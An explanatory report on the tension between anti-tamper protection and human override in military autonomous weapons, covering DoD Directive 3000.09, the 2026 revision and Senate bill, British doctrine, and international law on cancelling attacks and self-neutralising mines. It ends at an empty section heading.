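# Anti-tamper protection and human override in military autonomous systems

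## What do self-protection and human override mean in a weapon?

Military autonomous systems are weapons and vehicles that do part of their work, such as steering, searching or choosing a target, without a person directing each step. They include small attack drones, guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and uncrewed boats that patrol harbours. The armed forces that buy them expect an enemy to jam the machines' radios, feed them false signals, break into their software, shoot at them and take apart any it captures. They therefore ask for machines that can withstand all of this and that a commander can stop.

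Self-protection and human override are hard to combine because both depend on how the weapon responds to outside signals. A munition that ignores its radio for the last minute of flight is very hard to jam, but its operator cannot call it off during that time. If it instead turns away at any stop signal, the enemy can call it off as easily as the operator can.

Most of the public vocabulary for autonomous weapons comes from the Pentagon, especially its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The 2023 text is still the usual starting point for debates about these weapons.

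### What a machine can protect

"Self-protection" covers at least three jobs, and a machine can do one of them well and the others not at all.

Anti-tamper is engineering meant to deter, delay or detect the extraction or alteration of a system's critical technology. An enemy who captures a drone can learn how to copy it, or how to defeat others of its type. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) aims to protect critical program information, meaning the parts of a US system whose loss would take away its military advantage. *What Is Anti Tamper*, from the department's anti-tamper office, lists four approaches: deter, impede, detect and respond. A response is an action or penalty that follows once the system has detected tampering. The idea also applies outside electronics. The US military's dictionary, *JP 1-02* (2009), defines an "antirecovery device" as anything in a naval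 mine that stops an enemy from learning how the mechanism works.

Anti-tamper protection keeps out foreign buyers as well as enemies. The 2015 policy also covers exports, so that the United States can sell weapons abroad without giving away the technology inside them. A foreign army may own, command and fire a weapon but be unable to access parts of it.

Keeping the weapon working is a separate job. Jamming swamps a receiver with noise. Spoofing feeds it false signals that pass for real ones, such as a false satellite position. A cyber attack targets the software. Bondar and Mande call the link to a human operator the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share, because most of them crash or drift off course when it is cut. A designer can respond by hardening the link or by making the weapon need it less. The choice matters a great deal for override, because a weapon that can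 work without a link may have no way to receive a commander's order to stop, which a hardened link would still carry.

Self-protection can also mean defending the body of the machine with armour, evasive manoeuvres or guns. How much this matters depends on the machine's price. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) put the likely cost of a Switchblade 300, a small American munition that destroys itself when it attacks, at around $50,000. Militaries do not armour such a cheap, single-use weapon. Protection matters more for a large uncrewed ship, which costs far more, and the Department of Defense already makes separate provision for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

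### Ways of stopping one

An override is any authorised human intervention that changes or stops what a system is doing. People use the word for several different acts, and a weapon that permits one may not permit the others.

| Override | What it does | Link and credential | Time available | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Ends an attack already under way | A live link during the attack, and a valid credential | Often seconds | Steering, with enough height or room to turn away |
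| Recall | Brings a launched system back or sends it to a holding area | A link for at least one message, and a valid credential | Until fuel or battery runs too low | Engine, navigation, and somewhere safe to go |
| Deactivation | Switches off the weapon or one of its functions, such as firing | By radio, a link and a credential; by hand, access to the machine | Anything from seconds to days | The circuit that cuts the function off |
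| Command destruct | Destroys a vehicle or ends its flight by remote command | A link and a credential | Until the vehicle threatens people below | The receiver, and the charge or engine cut-off |

Aborting an attack is the form of human override that matters most in arguments about weapons, and it allows the least time. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" feature. According to the company's announcement, carried in ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), an operator can cancel an attack within seconds of impact and then send the munition at a target again. This is the manufacturer's own claim, and it does not cover how well the feature works when someone is jamming the link.

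Recall requires less speed but a more capable machine. Bode and Watts note that operators can wave off many munitions of this kind but can recover only some of them. When an operator calls off an attack by a munition that can't be recovered, an armed aircraft is still flying on a dwindling battery, and somebody has to decide where it comes down.

### Who chooses the target

The override matters more in some weapons than in others. The Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by how sophisticated the machine is.

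A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Switchblade 600, a larger relative of the 300, is a fair example. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that operators largely flew the earlier versions by hand and gave up control only for the final dive, although the guidance system could keep steering toward a selected target after the data link had failed.

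An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets with no further intervention. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, which since the early 1990s has been able to find enemy radar transmitters and dive into them. (Bode and Watts add that it is unclear whether anybody has actually fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode.)

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can intervene and terminate engagements. One example is a warship's gun that picks out and fires on incoming missiles while a sailor watches the screen with a stop control at hand. The gun counts as autonomous because the sailor does not approve each shot, and it keeps firing if the sailor does nothing.

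A weapon's classification depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", which would make it operator-supervised. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security points out that this means a drone that could operate as an autonomous weapon is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one.

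For human override, the practical difference between semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons is what they can do after losing contact with the operator. If an enemy cuts the link before anybody has chosen a target, a semi-autonomous weapon has nothing it may attack. An operator-supervised weapon can still attack, unless its designers have programmed it to hold fire. The difference narrows once the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has selected a target, because that weapon may then also carry through the attack unless it receives a stop command.

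The label "operator-supervised" is therefore more demanding than it looks. Under the department's definition, the operator can step in even when the weapon has failed, and the listed causes of failure include jamming and spoofing. On a plain reading, a weapon does not qualify if its stop button works only when the enemy is not interfering with the radio link.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An override is a privileged command from outside the machine that overrules whatever the machine is doing. The onboard receiver detects a radio signal, but the signal alone does not identify the sender, so the machine must authenticate the command. Authentication checks that the command comes from someone entitled to give it and that nobody has altered it or replayed an old one. *JP 1-02* describes the purpose of authentication as protection against "acceptance of a fraudulent transmission".

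Like any test, it can fail in two directions. The weapon can obey a false stop, or it can refuse a true one.

If a weapon obeys a false stop, the only loss may be one munition. The harm is much greater if the same forgery works on every unit of the type, because the enemy can then disable the whole stock. A forged recall could even deliver an intact weapon to the enemy, including its warhead and secrets. If a weapon refuses a true stop, the strike goes ahead after the commander has tried to prevent it. The result may be an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

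Rocket launches provide a rare pair of published numbers for the two errors. Range safety staff can destroy a rocket that strays, and a US federal rule, in the text that CustomsMobile carried in February 2026, sets limits for the ground system that sends the command. The system's predicted reliability must be 0.999 at the 95 percent confidence level, and the probability that it transmits an undesired or inadvertent command during flight must be below 1 in 10 million. The rule therefore allows up to about one chance in a thousand that the system fails, but the limit for sending an unwanted stop is ten thousand times lower. This comparison is loose because the two figures measure somewhat different things. The figures also can't be applied to a battlefield, because they describe random failures and not a forger who keeps trying whatever works.

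Jamming can also defeat an override. If noise drowns out the stop signal, the receiver has nothing to accept or reject, so the attack goes ahead even though the receiver has made no error. Engineers call this state lost link. The weapon then follows its default behaviour, the action programmed for when no valid command arrives. Authentication does not solve this problem. A dependable override has to work despite jamming as well as keep out forged commands, and a design can succeed at one and fail at the other.

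### One munition, from launch to capture

An imagined weapon makes it easier to see where self-protection and human override meet. The weapon is a loitering munition, which Bode and Watts define as an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use its sensors to hover over, detect and crash into targets. Operators usually launch a missile at a target that somebody has already located, but they can launch a loitering munition before anyone has located a target and have it wait in the air. This one fits in a tube that a soldier can carry, and has a camera, a small warhead and a two-way data link to a ground control station. It is semi-autonomous, meaning that the operator must select the target but the munition can then follow it unaided.

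Before launch, the crew loads a search area, a default behaviour and the secret keys that will mark their commands as genuine. At this point they can easily stop the weapon by leaving it in the tube. After launch, every override travels by radio and works only as well as the keys and settings the crew loaded.

During the search, the munition circles over a road for 20 minutes. The enemy starts jamming, and the picture breaks up. At about the same time, friendly troops move into the area, and the operator sends a recall. If the message gets through and passes the check, the munition turns for its holding area. If not, it follows its default behaviour, which someone wrote weeks ago without knowing about those troops. The enemy may also be sending a forged recall to capture the munition. In this phase, protection and override both need a link that resists jamming and a check that rejects forgeries.

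Stopping the weapon is harder during the attack. In a hypothetical case, the operator selects a truck and the munition begins its dive from 600 metres at 60 metres per second, so it will hit in ten seconds. Five seconds in, a bus pulls up beside the truck. The operator takes two seconds to see it and press the abort. Sending and checking the signal takes half a second, and the munition needs another second and a half to pull clear. That leaves one second. If jamming garbles the first message and the repeat arrives more than a second later, a genuine abort command comes too late. Every real abort has to fit these steps into the time left before impact.

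These last seconds are also when the designer has most reason to make the munition independent of its link. Interference from a jammer close to the truck is strongest just as the munition arrives, so guidance that tracks the target without a radio signal lets many attacks succeed that would otherwise fail. It also completes attacks that the operator is trying to abort. A munition that steers itself through the dive can still act on a wave-off, provided its receiver stays on and a signal can reach it.

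Suppose the munition misses, the warhead does not go off, and an enemy soldier carries it away. The operator has no attack left to abort, and the radio is probably broken or out of range, so the anti-tamper protection has to work without the operator's help. But the capture could still compromise human override of the other munitions in the air. If they share a key with the captured one, anyone who extracts that key could forge stop commands for all of them.

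The cryptographic key is not critical program information. *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, training material from the Defense Acquisition University, lists cryptographic solutions among the things the term excludes, along with waypoints and target locations. Keys come under communications security, a related field with its own rules. The Department of Defense assigns the National Security Agency to confirm that the cryptographic protection is as strong as the anti-tamper level requires. This is sensible because protecting a seeker does little good if the key beside it is easy to read.

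### Where the two agree

Much of this engineering serves both self-protection and human override. The same check rejects an enemy's false stop command and accepts a commander's real one, so the designer can give the abort command real power. Without that check, the designer would have to choose between a weapon that anybody can stop and one that nobody can. In a single passage on the Switchblade 600's features, the defence publisher Janes lists an encrypted data link, a satellite receiver hardened against spoofing, and the wave-off.

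Self-protection can interfere with human override when it works by making outside signals unnecessary. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025, can operate where jamming rules out radio control, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator, according to Just Security. Bondar and Mande doubt that anyone has yet fielded full autonomy, though they think the V2U comes closest. If the reports are right, jamming its control link will not stop a V2U in flight, and a Russian officer who wants to call off the attack may have no way to stop it either.

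## What does DoD Directive 3000.09 require of each?

US policy would not forbid an American weapon like the V2U. Under Directive 3000.09, its developers would need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. They would have to show that the design allowed for human judgment and resisted enemy interference, but not necessarily that an officer could call the weapon off once it was in the air.

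The directive is an internal Department of Defense order, not a statute. The current version, issued in January 2023, replaced one from 2012. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### Stopping the weapon

As a general rule, the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is not formally defined. Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon operates. The standard does not require constant control. An operator who studies the area, chooses the munition and sets its limits before launch may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody can communicate with the weapon afterwards.

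The directive's most concrete clause on stopping requires testing and training to give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, the weapon must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The weapon must therefore be able to stop itself, which is different from a person being able to stop it.

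The clause can still be quite protective under jamming, because a weapon without a link can't obtain more input and so must terminate the engagement if it is about to exceed its limits. But losing the link alone does not trigger the clause. A munition that has lost contact is still within its limits, and may continue, if it can hit the selected truck on time and inside the search area.

Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a weapon is still within its limits. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a particular formation that an operator has selected, but not a general class of target, such as one model of tank. It may be unclear whether the scattered tanks are still the selected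 formation. If they aren't, the drones should stop or get new instructions. A swarm that is out of radio contact can't get new instructions, and it will stop only if its programmers foresaw the problem.

The directive also requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". For a munition with no radio, a switch on the launch tube and a page in the manual might be enough, because the clause does not require that operators be able to deactivate the munition in flight.

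The nearest thing to a general override rule comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020 and the directive repeats. One principle, "governable", calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The word "deployed" suggests that this ability has to last beyond launch. However, the principle applies only to AI capabilities, and only when a system behaves in unintended ways. Read literally, it does not cover the earlier example of a munition diving at a truck when a bus pulls up. The change in the situation is an ordinary reason to abort, but the munition is still doing what its operator told it to do. The wording also leaves open whether a person must be able to deactivate the system or whether an automatic cut-off would be enough.

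The directive allows some weapons that nobody can call back, and it does not require them to have an abort link. Its semi-autonomous category expressly includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further help, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only selected targets are in front of the seeker when it switches on. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon must by definition let an operator terminate engagements, but the directive does not require developers to build that kind of weapon instead of another.

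### Protecting the weapon

The directive requires a weapon's hardware and software to have "appropriate" anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity and system safety. What counts as appropriate depends on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of unauthorised parties interfering with the weapon.

This standard differs from the one in the Pentagon's 2015 anti-tamper policy, which is meant to prevent the loss of American military advantage. A cheap drone built from commercial parts may contain no technology worth hiding, and so need little protection under that policy. The directive would still call for strong protection if an enemy could break into the drone's software and send it against friendly troops.

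The same clause requires the weapon's human-machine interfaces and controls to be scaled to those consequences. A weapon that could do great harm by mistake, or in the wrong hands, therefore needs both better protection and better controls. Stated this generally, the two requirements do not conflict.

The directive also requires the military services to make any AI in their weapons resilient against spoofing and other adversarial attacks. Testers must repeatedly probe the software for cyber weaknesses. The services must do appropriate testing even when a programme has no formal survivability target. After a weapon enters service, they must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that would require new tests of whether it still avoids unintended engagements and resists interference.

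One of the testing requirements is in tension with anti-tamper protection, which exists partly to prevent alteration. Before fielding, tests must demonstrate that the department can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming works as a slow override for a whole stock of weapons, because engineers who could not stop one munition in flight can still prevent the same behaviour in the rest. But the easier it is for a maintenance crew to load new software in the field, the more carefully the weapon has to check where that software came from.

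### The senior review

For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, officials check the controls and the protection together, once before formal development and once before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
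| Human control | The design allows appropriate human judgment; the weapon keeps within its limits, terminates the engagement or obtains more input | Demonstrations show that interfaces, doctrine and training allow that judgment; operators have clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions |
| Protection | The design, including anti-tamper and cybersecurity, minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Anti-tamper, cyber survivability and cybersecurity measures are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
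| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests cover those conditions and demonstrate rapid reprogramming |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The requirement to terminate an engagement that exceeds its limits appears only in the design-stage checklist. The checklist officials use before fielding covers performance and reliability in more general terms. The general testing policy still applies, but this second checklist does not specifically require officials to confirm that the weapon stops.

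Many weapons are exempt from this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if none of their modes is intended to be autonomous. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and the 2023 text extends this exemption to guns located away from the base and to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. These defensive weapons may not select people as targets. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of electronic attack, are also exempt.

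The directive requires the same senior review for an attack drone that selects its own targets whether or not it has a stop control. A stop control might help persuade the reviewers to approve the drone.

When the military need is urgent, any one of the four officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver covers the approvals and the two checklists, but not the design rules elsewhere in the directive. The directive still requires a weapon fielded under a waiver to have anti-tamper protection and procedures for deactivating it, but the weapon can be fielded without three senior officials having verified that it has them.

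The directive does not apply to mines, unexploded ordnance, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unarmed platforms. Excluding mines is a problem for human override, since a mine may remain armed long after a commander has stopped wanting it there. Excluding unarmed platforms matters more for anti-tamper protection. An enemy may learn more from a captured surveillance drone than from a captured small munition, but the drone's protection depends on other rules, such as the anti-tamper policy.

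### When the two requirements collide

The directive contains no rule for choosing between protection and override. A designer who wants a munition to ignore its radio during the final dive could cite the requirement to function against enemy countermeasures, although the requirement for human judgment counts against that design. The directive requires only "appropriate" protection and "appropriate" levels of human judgment, so the designer could defend either choice.

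The directive comes closest to settling the matter in its definition of "failure", which counts jamming as a cause. Weapons must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but this does not necessarily mean that a jammed weapon should give up its attack. Under the definition, minimising means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

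That is a sensible reservation for a military to make. If every weapon aborted when it lost contact, an enemy could shield a target by parking a jammer beside it. But unlike the federal rule for rocket launches, the directive sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee research priorities, including establishing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Until somebody sets a threshold for a particular weapon, the responsible officials decide how much risk is acceptable.

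The directive counts collateral damage as an unintended engagement if it is unacceptable and goes beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If the munition hits the truck and kills the passengers in the bus, the attack could qualify, even though the guidance worked perfectly. A designer who leaves out the late abort accepts some risk of unintended engagements so that more attacks succeed under jamming. The directive permits this tradeoff but gives no method for weighing it, and for a semi-autonomous munition the senior reviewers may never see it.

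### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense once had a rule about lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on board, or integrated with, unmanned platforms. Under the 2012 version of the directive, designers had to make sure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

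This clause only kept jamming from turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. A drone that had lost contact could still finish an attack on a target its operator had chosen, and the clause did not require it to return, circle or crash.

The 2023 version has no equivalent clause. Its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons preserves some of the old clause's effect, because it covers only weapons with no intended autonomous mode. A drone programmed to find its own targets after losing contact has such a mode, so it needs senior approval unless another exemption applies. Deleting the clause may have changed less in practice than it seems, because the 2012 version also appears to have let developers seek senior approval for a weapon that broke the clause.

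Still, the Pentagon gave up a clause that engineers could test by cutting the link and seeing whether the weapon selected new targets. The 2023 exemption depends on how the department intends the weapon to function. If a software fault makes a drone choose a new target when its link fails, the drone violates only the general requirement to minimise failures, because the directive no longer has a specific rule for lost links. The 2023 text contains no explanation for the deletion. Its drafters may have thought that the definitions made the clause redundant, or they may have wanted more freedom for weapons that work under jamming.

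The standard for testing and training changed too. Under the 2012 directive, these measures "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, keep within their limits and are sufficiently robust. The 2023 directive changed "will ensure" to "will provide sufficient confidence". The newer phrase is softer, and it is harder to hold a programme to it because the directive attaches no number to "sufficient". It is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a complicated weapon will behave against an enemy who adapts. However, the 2023 section on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

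The 2023 version is stricter in several other respects. The 2012 clause on limits covered only the timeframe of an engagement, and the current one adds geography and other constraints. Senior reviewers must now verify seven things at each stage, up from five before development and six before fielding. The additions include risks to non-targets and consistency with the AI principles.

The 2023 version of the directive also describes the enemy threat more broadly. The 2012 version refers to loss of control of the system to unauthorised parties, which suggests hijacking. The 2023 version refers to unauthorised parties interfering with the system's operation, which can also cover an enemy who only blocks the link.

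The 2023 directive loosened the urgent-need waiver. The 2012 version apparently required the three reviewing officials to request the waiver together, and it did not let them waive the legal review. The 2023 version drops the legal-review exception, although a separate clause still requires the services to arrange legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### The revision due in September 2026

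The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by September 3. It also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year and keep it consistent with a broader policy on military AI.

Under that policy, AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and companies and adversaries must not be able to disable them. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. This definition is closer to human override than most of the 2023 directive is, but it is equally vague about timing, since corrective action could mean an abort command two seconds before impact or a software patch the following week.

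Some members of Congress worried that the revision would weaken human control. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking what considerations were going into it, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Pentagon official told the outlet that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is inaccurate, because the phrase does not appear in the 2023 text and autonomous weapons by definition need no further human input.

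Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, was less concerned about the new revision. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, though he would like Congress to write the human's central role into law.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no sign of a published revision. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), dated December 2, describes the department's timetable for a new headquarters to bring its drone efforts together. The deadlines cover staffing, guidance to the forces, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not a new directive. The Pentagon may have circulated a revision internally, but the 2023 version is still the latest public one.

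### What the Senate bill would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting parts of the directive into law and adding firmer override requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and include methods for intervention or termination. The weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data for their controllers, and records of how they selected targets.

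The bill text in Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) would prohibit applying lethal force with AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The committee thus kept the directive's central phrase, but NOTUS found that the bill does not describe what that judgment would look like.

The requirement for a termination method would fill the largest gap in the directive if it applied to every weapon, but whether it does depends on how it is qualified. The committee largely followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but also adopted substantial parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's version, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), requires a way to intervene or terminate only "to the maximum extent practicable"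 and "when appropriate given system design". Under that wording, the maker of a fire-and-forget missile could argue that an abort link is not appropriate for a missile with no radio, using its own design decision to justify the omission.

Kelly's bill also calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when an autonomous system is degraded, jammed or spoofed. For an armed ground vehicle with soldiers nearby, this could be a switch on the hull. For a munition many kilometres away, manual control requires a signal, which the jammer is meant to block, so the designer would need a second link that the jammer did not affect. Programming the munition to break off its attack when it lost contact might be a good fail-safe, but it would not be manual control.

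Coons's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) addresses what level of human judgment is appropriate. It would sort weapons into two levels, according to whether a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or a moderate to high risk. The scale is crude, and most weapons that carry explosives would presumably fall into the upper level. But it would at least tie the amount of human judgment to the harm a weapon could do, as the directive already does for anti-tamper protection.

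The committee's bill would also create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. The data could show how often operators tried and failed to stop a weapon, if units reported those cases. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

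The committee approved the bill 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), and sent it to the full Senate on June 15 as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The last action BillTrack50 lists is the July 23 withdrawal of a motion to begin considering it. The bill would also establish a command for robotic and autonomous systems, but that part, at least, had probably not become law by November 30. Vincent reports that the leaders of the Pentagon's own project to create such a command were then still planning talks with Congress about its powers, and that they noted what Hegseth could do if legislation did not come.

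## What do allied doctrine and international law require?

Britain requires human control over autonomous weapons. This sounds stricter than the American standard of human judgment, but Britain's main rulebook does not expressly require a way to call a weapon off. Britain and many other US allies have also accepted a treaty duty, which the United States has not, to cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the attack would be unlawful. Older treaties require some mines and torpedoes, weapons that nobody can call off, to disarm themselves.

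### Britain and other allies

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, is Britain's main rulebook for military AI. It covers personnel software as well as weapons, and it has no clause on aborting an attack or deactivating a system in flight. Its central standard is "meaningful human control", which the ministry expects people to exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". For every agreed use, a project must state where that involvement happens and who is accountable.

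Humans must also remain in control of the system's effects, which differs from controlling the machine. A commander might meet this requirement before launch, as with the American standard.

The closest equivalent to a stop rule in JSP 936 is that if an operational system goes outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of use until the appropriate level of command has reviewed it. Like the Pentagon's "governable" principle, this does not cover a commander who changes his mind about a weapon that is working properly. It also seems better suited to withdrawing a fleet from service than to diverting one munition in its last ten seconds. JSP 936 also requires projects to limit an AI component's behaviour, which they can do by place, time or function.

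The ministry is more specific about protection. Projects must analyse security threats in the intended operating context, including adversaries who feed the AI misleading inputs, and put safeguards in place. The ministry adds that a system may need to be "self-defending and self-monitoring, with minimal manual interference". That sentence is about cybersecurity, where it makes sense because software has to react to an intrusion faster than a technician can. But in a weapon, the operator's abort command is also manual interference, and the ministry does not discuss how the system should distinguish it from other kinds.

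JSP 936 requires designers to consider carefully whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" when an adversary pushes it outside the conditions it was built for. A munition that fails safe might break off its attack, while one that fails operational would carry on. The ministry does not prefer either. Where ethical risks trade off against military effectiveness, a designated officer must ensure that those risks are identified and managed. Projects with the highest risk rating go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. Britain therefore handles the conflict much as the United States does, by deciding who must approve the choice.

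Australia has published less. The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, hosts five draft procedures for units because the formal doctrine process has not yet released its own.

Britain, France and Australia have endorsed the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), along with dozens of other states. It calls for safeguards against failures, including the ability to respond when a deployed system shows unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not cover the ordinary case in which the weapon works as intended but the situation changes.

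### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, requires a party to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

Britain, France and Australia are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye are not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards a version of the duty as customary law that binds every state. Under the rule in its 2005 study of customary law, each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

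In the earlier example, a munition is diving at a truck when a bus pulls up. If the harm to the passengers would be excessive and the operator can still turn the munition away, the operator must do so. If the army had bought a cheaper munition with no abort link, the operator could do nothing about the bus, and it is less clear whether the army would have broken the law.

One argument is that the duty would mean little if a state could escape it by buying weapons that make compliance impossible. Article 57 also requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. If the army has two munitions that could destroy the truck and only one has a wave-off, choosing the other without a good reason looks like a failure to take a feasible precaution. Because Article 36 requires states to review new weapons for legality, the army should have considered the problem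 before it bought the munition.

One argument against a duty to fit an abort control is that armies in 1977 fired artillery shells that nobody could call back, as they do now, and the protocol did not ban them. For a gun crew, cancelling an attack means not firing the next round. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared its understanding that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack binds only people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. Even the ICRC does not argue that the law always requires control over the weapon itself. At the last session of the UN's expert talks on autonomous weapons, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate said that humans must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

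The case against a general duty seems stronger, but the comparison with artillery weakens the longer a weapon stays in the air. A shell usually lands within a minute or two of the decision to fire. A munition that searches for an hour may attack based on an hour-old judgment about who is in the area. Anyone who launches it with no means of recall has to be confident about what could happen there during that hour. That may be possible over empty sea, but it is much harder over a town. The law may not forbid a weapon without an abort link, but it limits where a commander can lawfully use one.

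When jamming cuts the link, the legal question is again whether the launch was lawful. The operator cannot in practice cancel the attack, so on the British reading the operator has done nothing wrong. But a commander who expected heavy jamming and still relied on the abort link to protect civilians may not have taken every feasible precaution.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would reduce the need for late cancellations. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then but protected by the afternoon, whereas a tank is much less likely to change status while the weapon is in flight. An abort control would still be needed, because civilians could gather beside the tank.

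### Weapons that disarm themselves

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 requires certain naval weapons to become harmless without a command. It bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so when they miss their target.

The rule for unanchored mines is in effect a lost-link rule, because the mine must follow a default behaviour set by the treaty once the minelayer loses control of it. Because some navies did not yet own such mines, the drafters let them use their existing stock on condition that they convert it as soon as possible.

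The amended mines protocol of 1996 applies the same idea through numerical limits. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of weapon. For anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, no more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still functions as a mine after 120 days.

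If an army scatters 1,000 of these mines, no more than 100 may be dangerous after a month, and no more than one after four months. If 100 fail to destroy themselves, the back-up therefore has to disable at least 99 of them. The limit of one in 1,000 happens to match the US limit for rocket destruct systems, although those systems have to work at once and the mines have 120 days.

The numbers do not apply to scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible". Many states, including Britain, France and Australia, have banned anti-personnel mines altogether under a separate 1997 treaty.

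Self-neutralisation, for example through a battery running down, avoids the problems of jamming and forgery because the weapon does not need a link or a key. A timer would eventually make a lost munition safe, but it would not save the bus because it cannot respond to new information.

Self-destruction can also help protect the weapon's technology. It leaves an enemy less to learn from than a mine that becomes inert, which is safer to recover and study than a live one.

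The 1996 protocol also contains the clearest rule in any of these texts on whether protecting a weapon or stopping it takes priority. Some mines carry an anti-handling device, which activates when somebody tampers with the mine. The protocol lets an army protect a live mine this way, but bans a self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device can still function after the mine no longer can. Such a device could kill a deminer who approached a mine that had switched itself off as intended. No comparable rule covers drones or other autonomous munitions.

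### The deactivation clause in the UN talks

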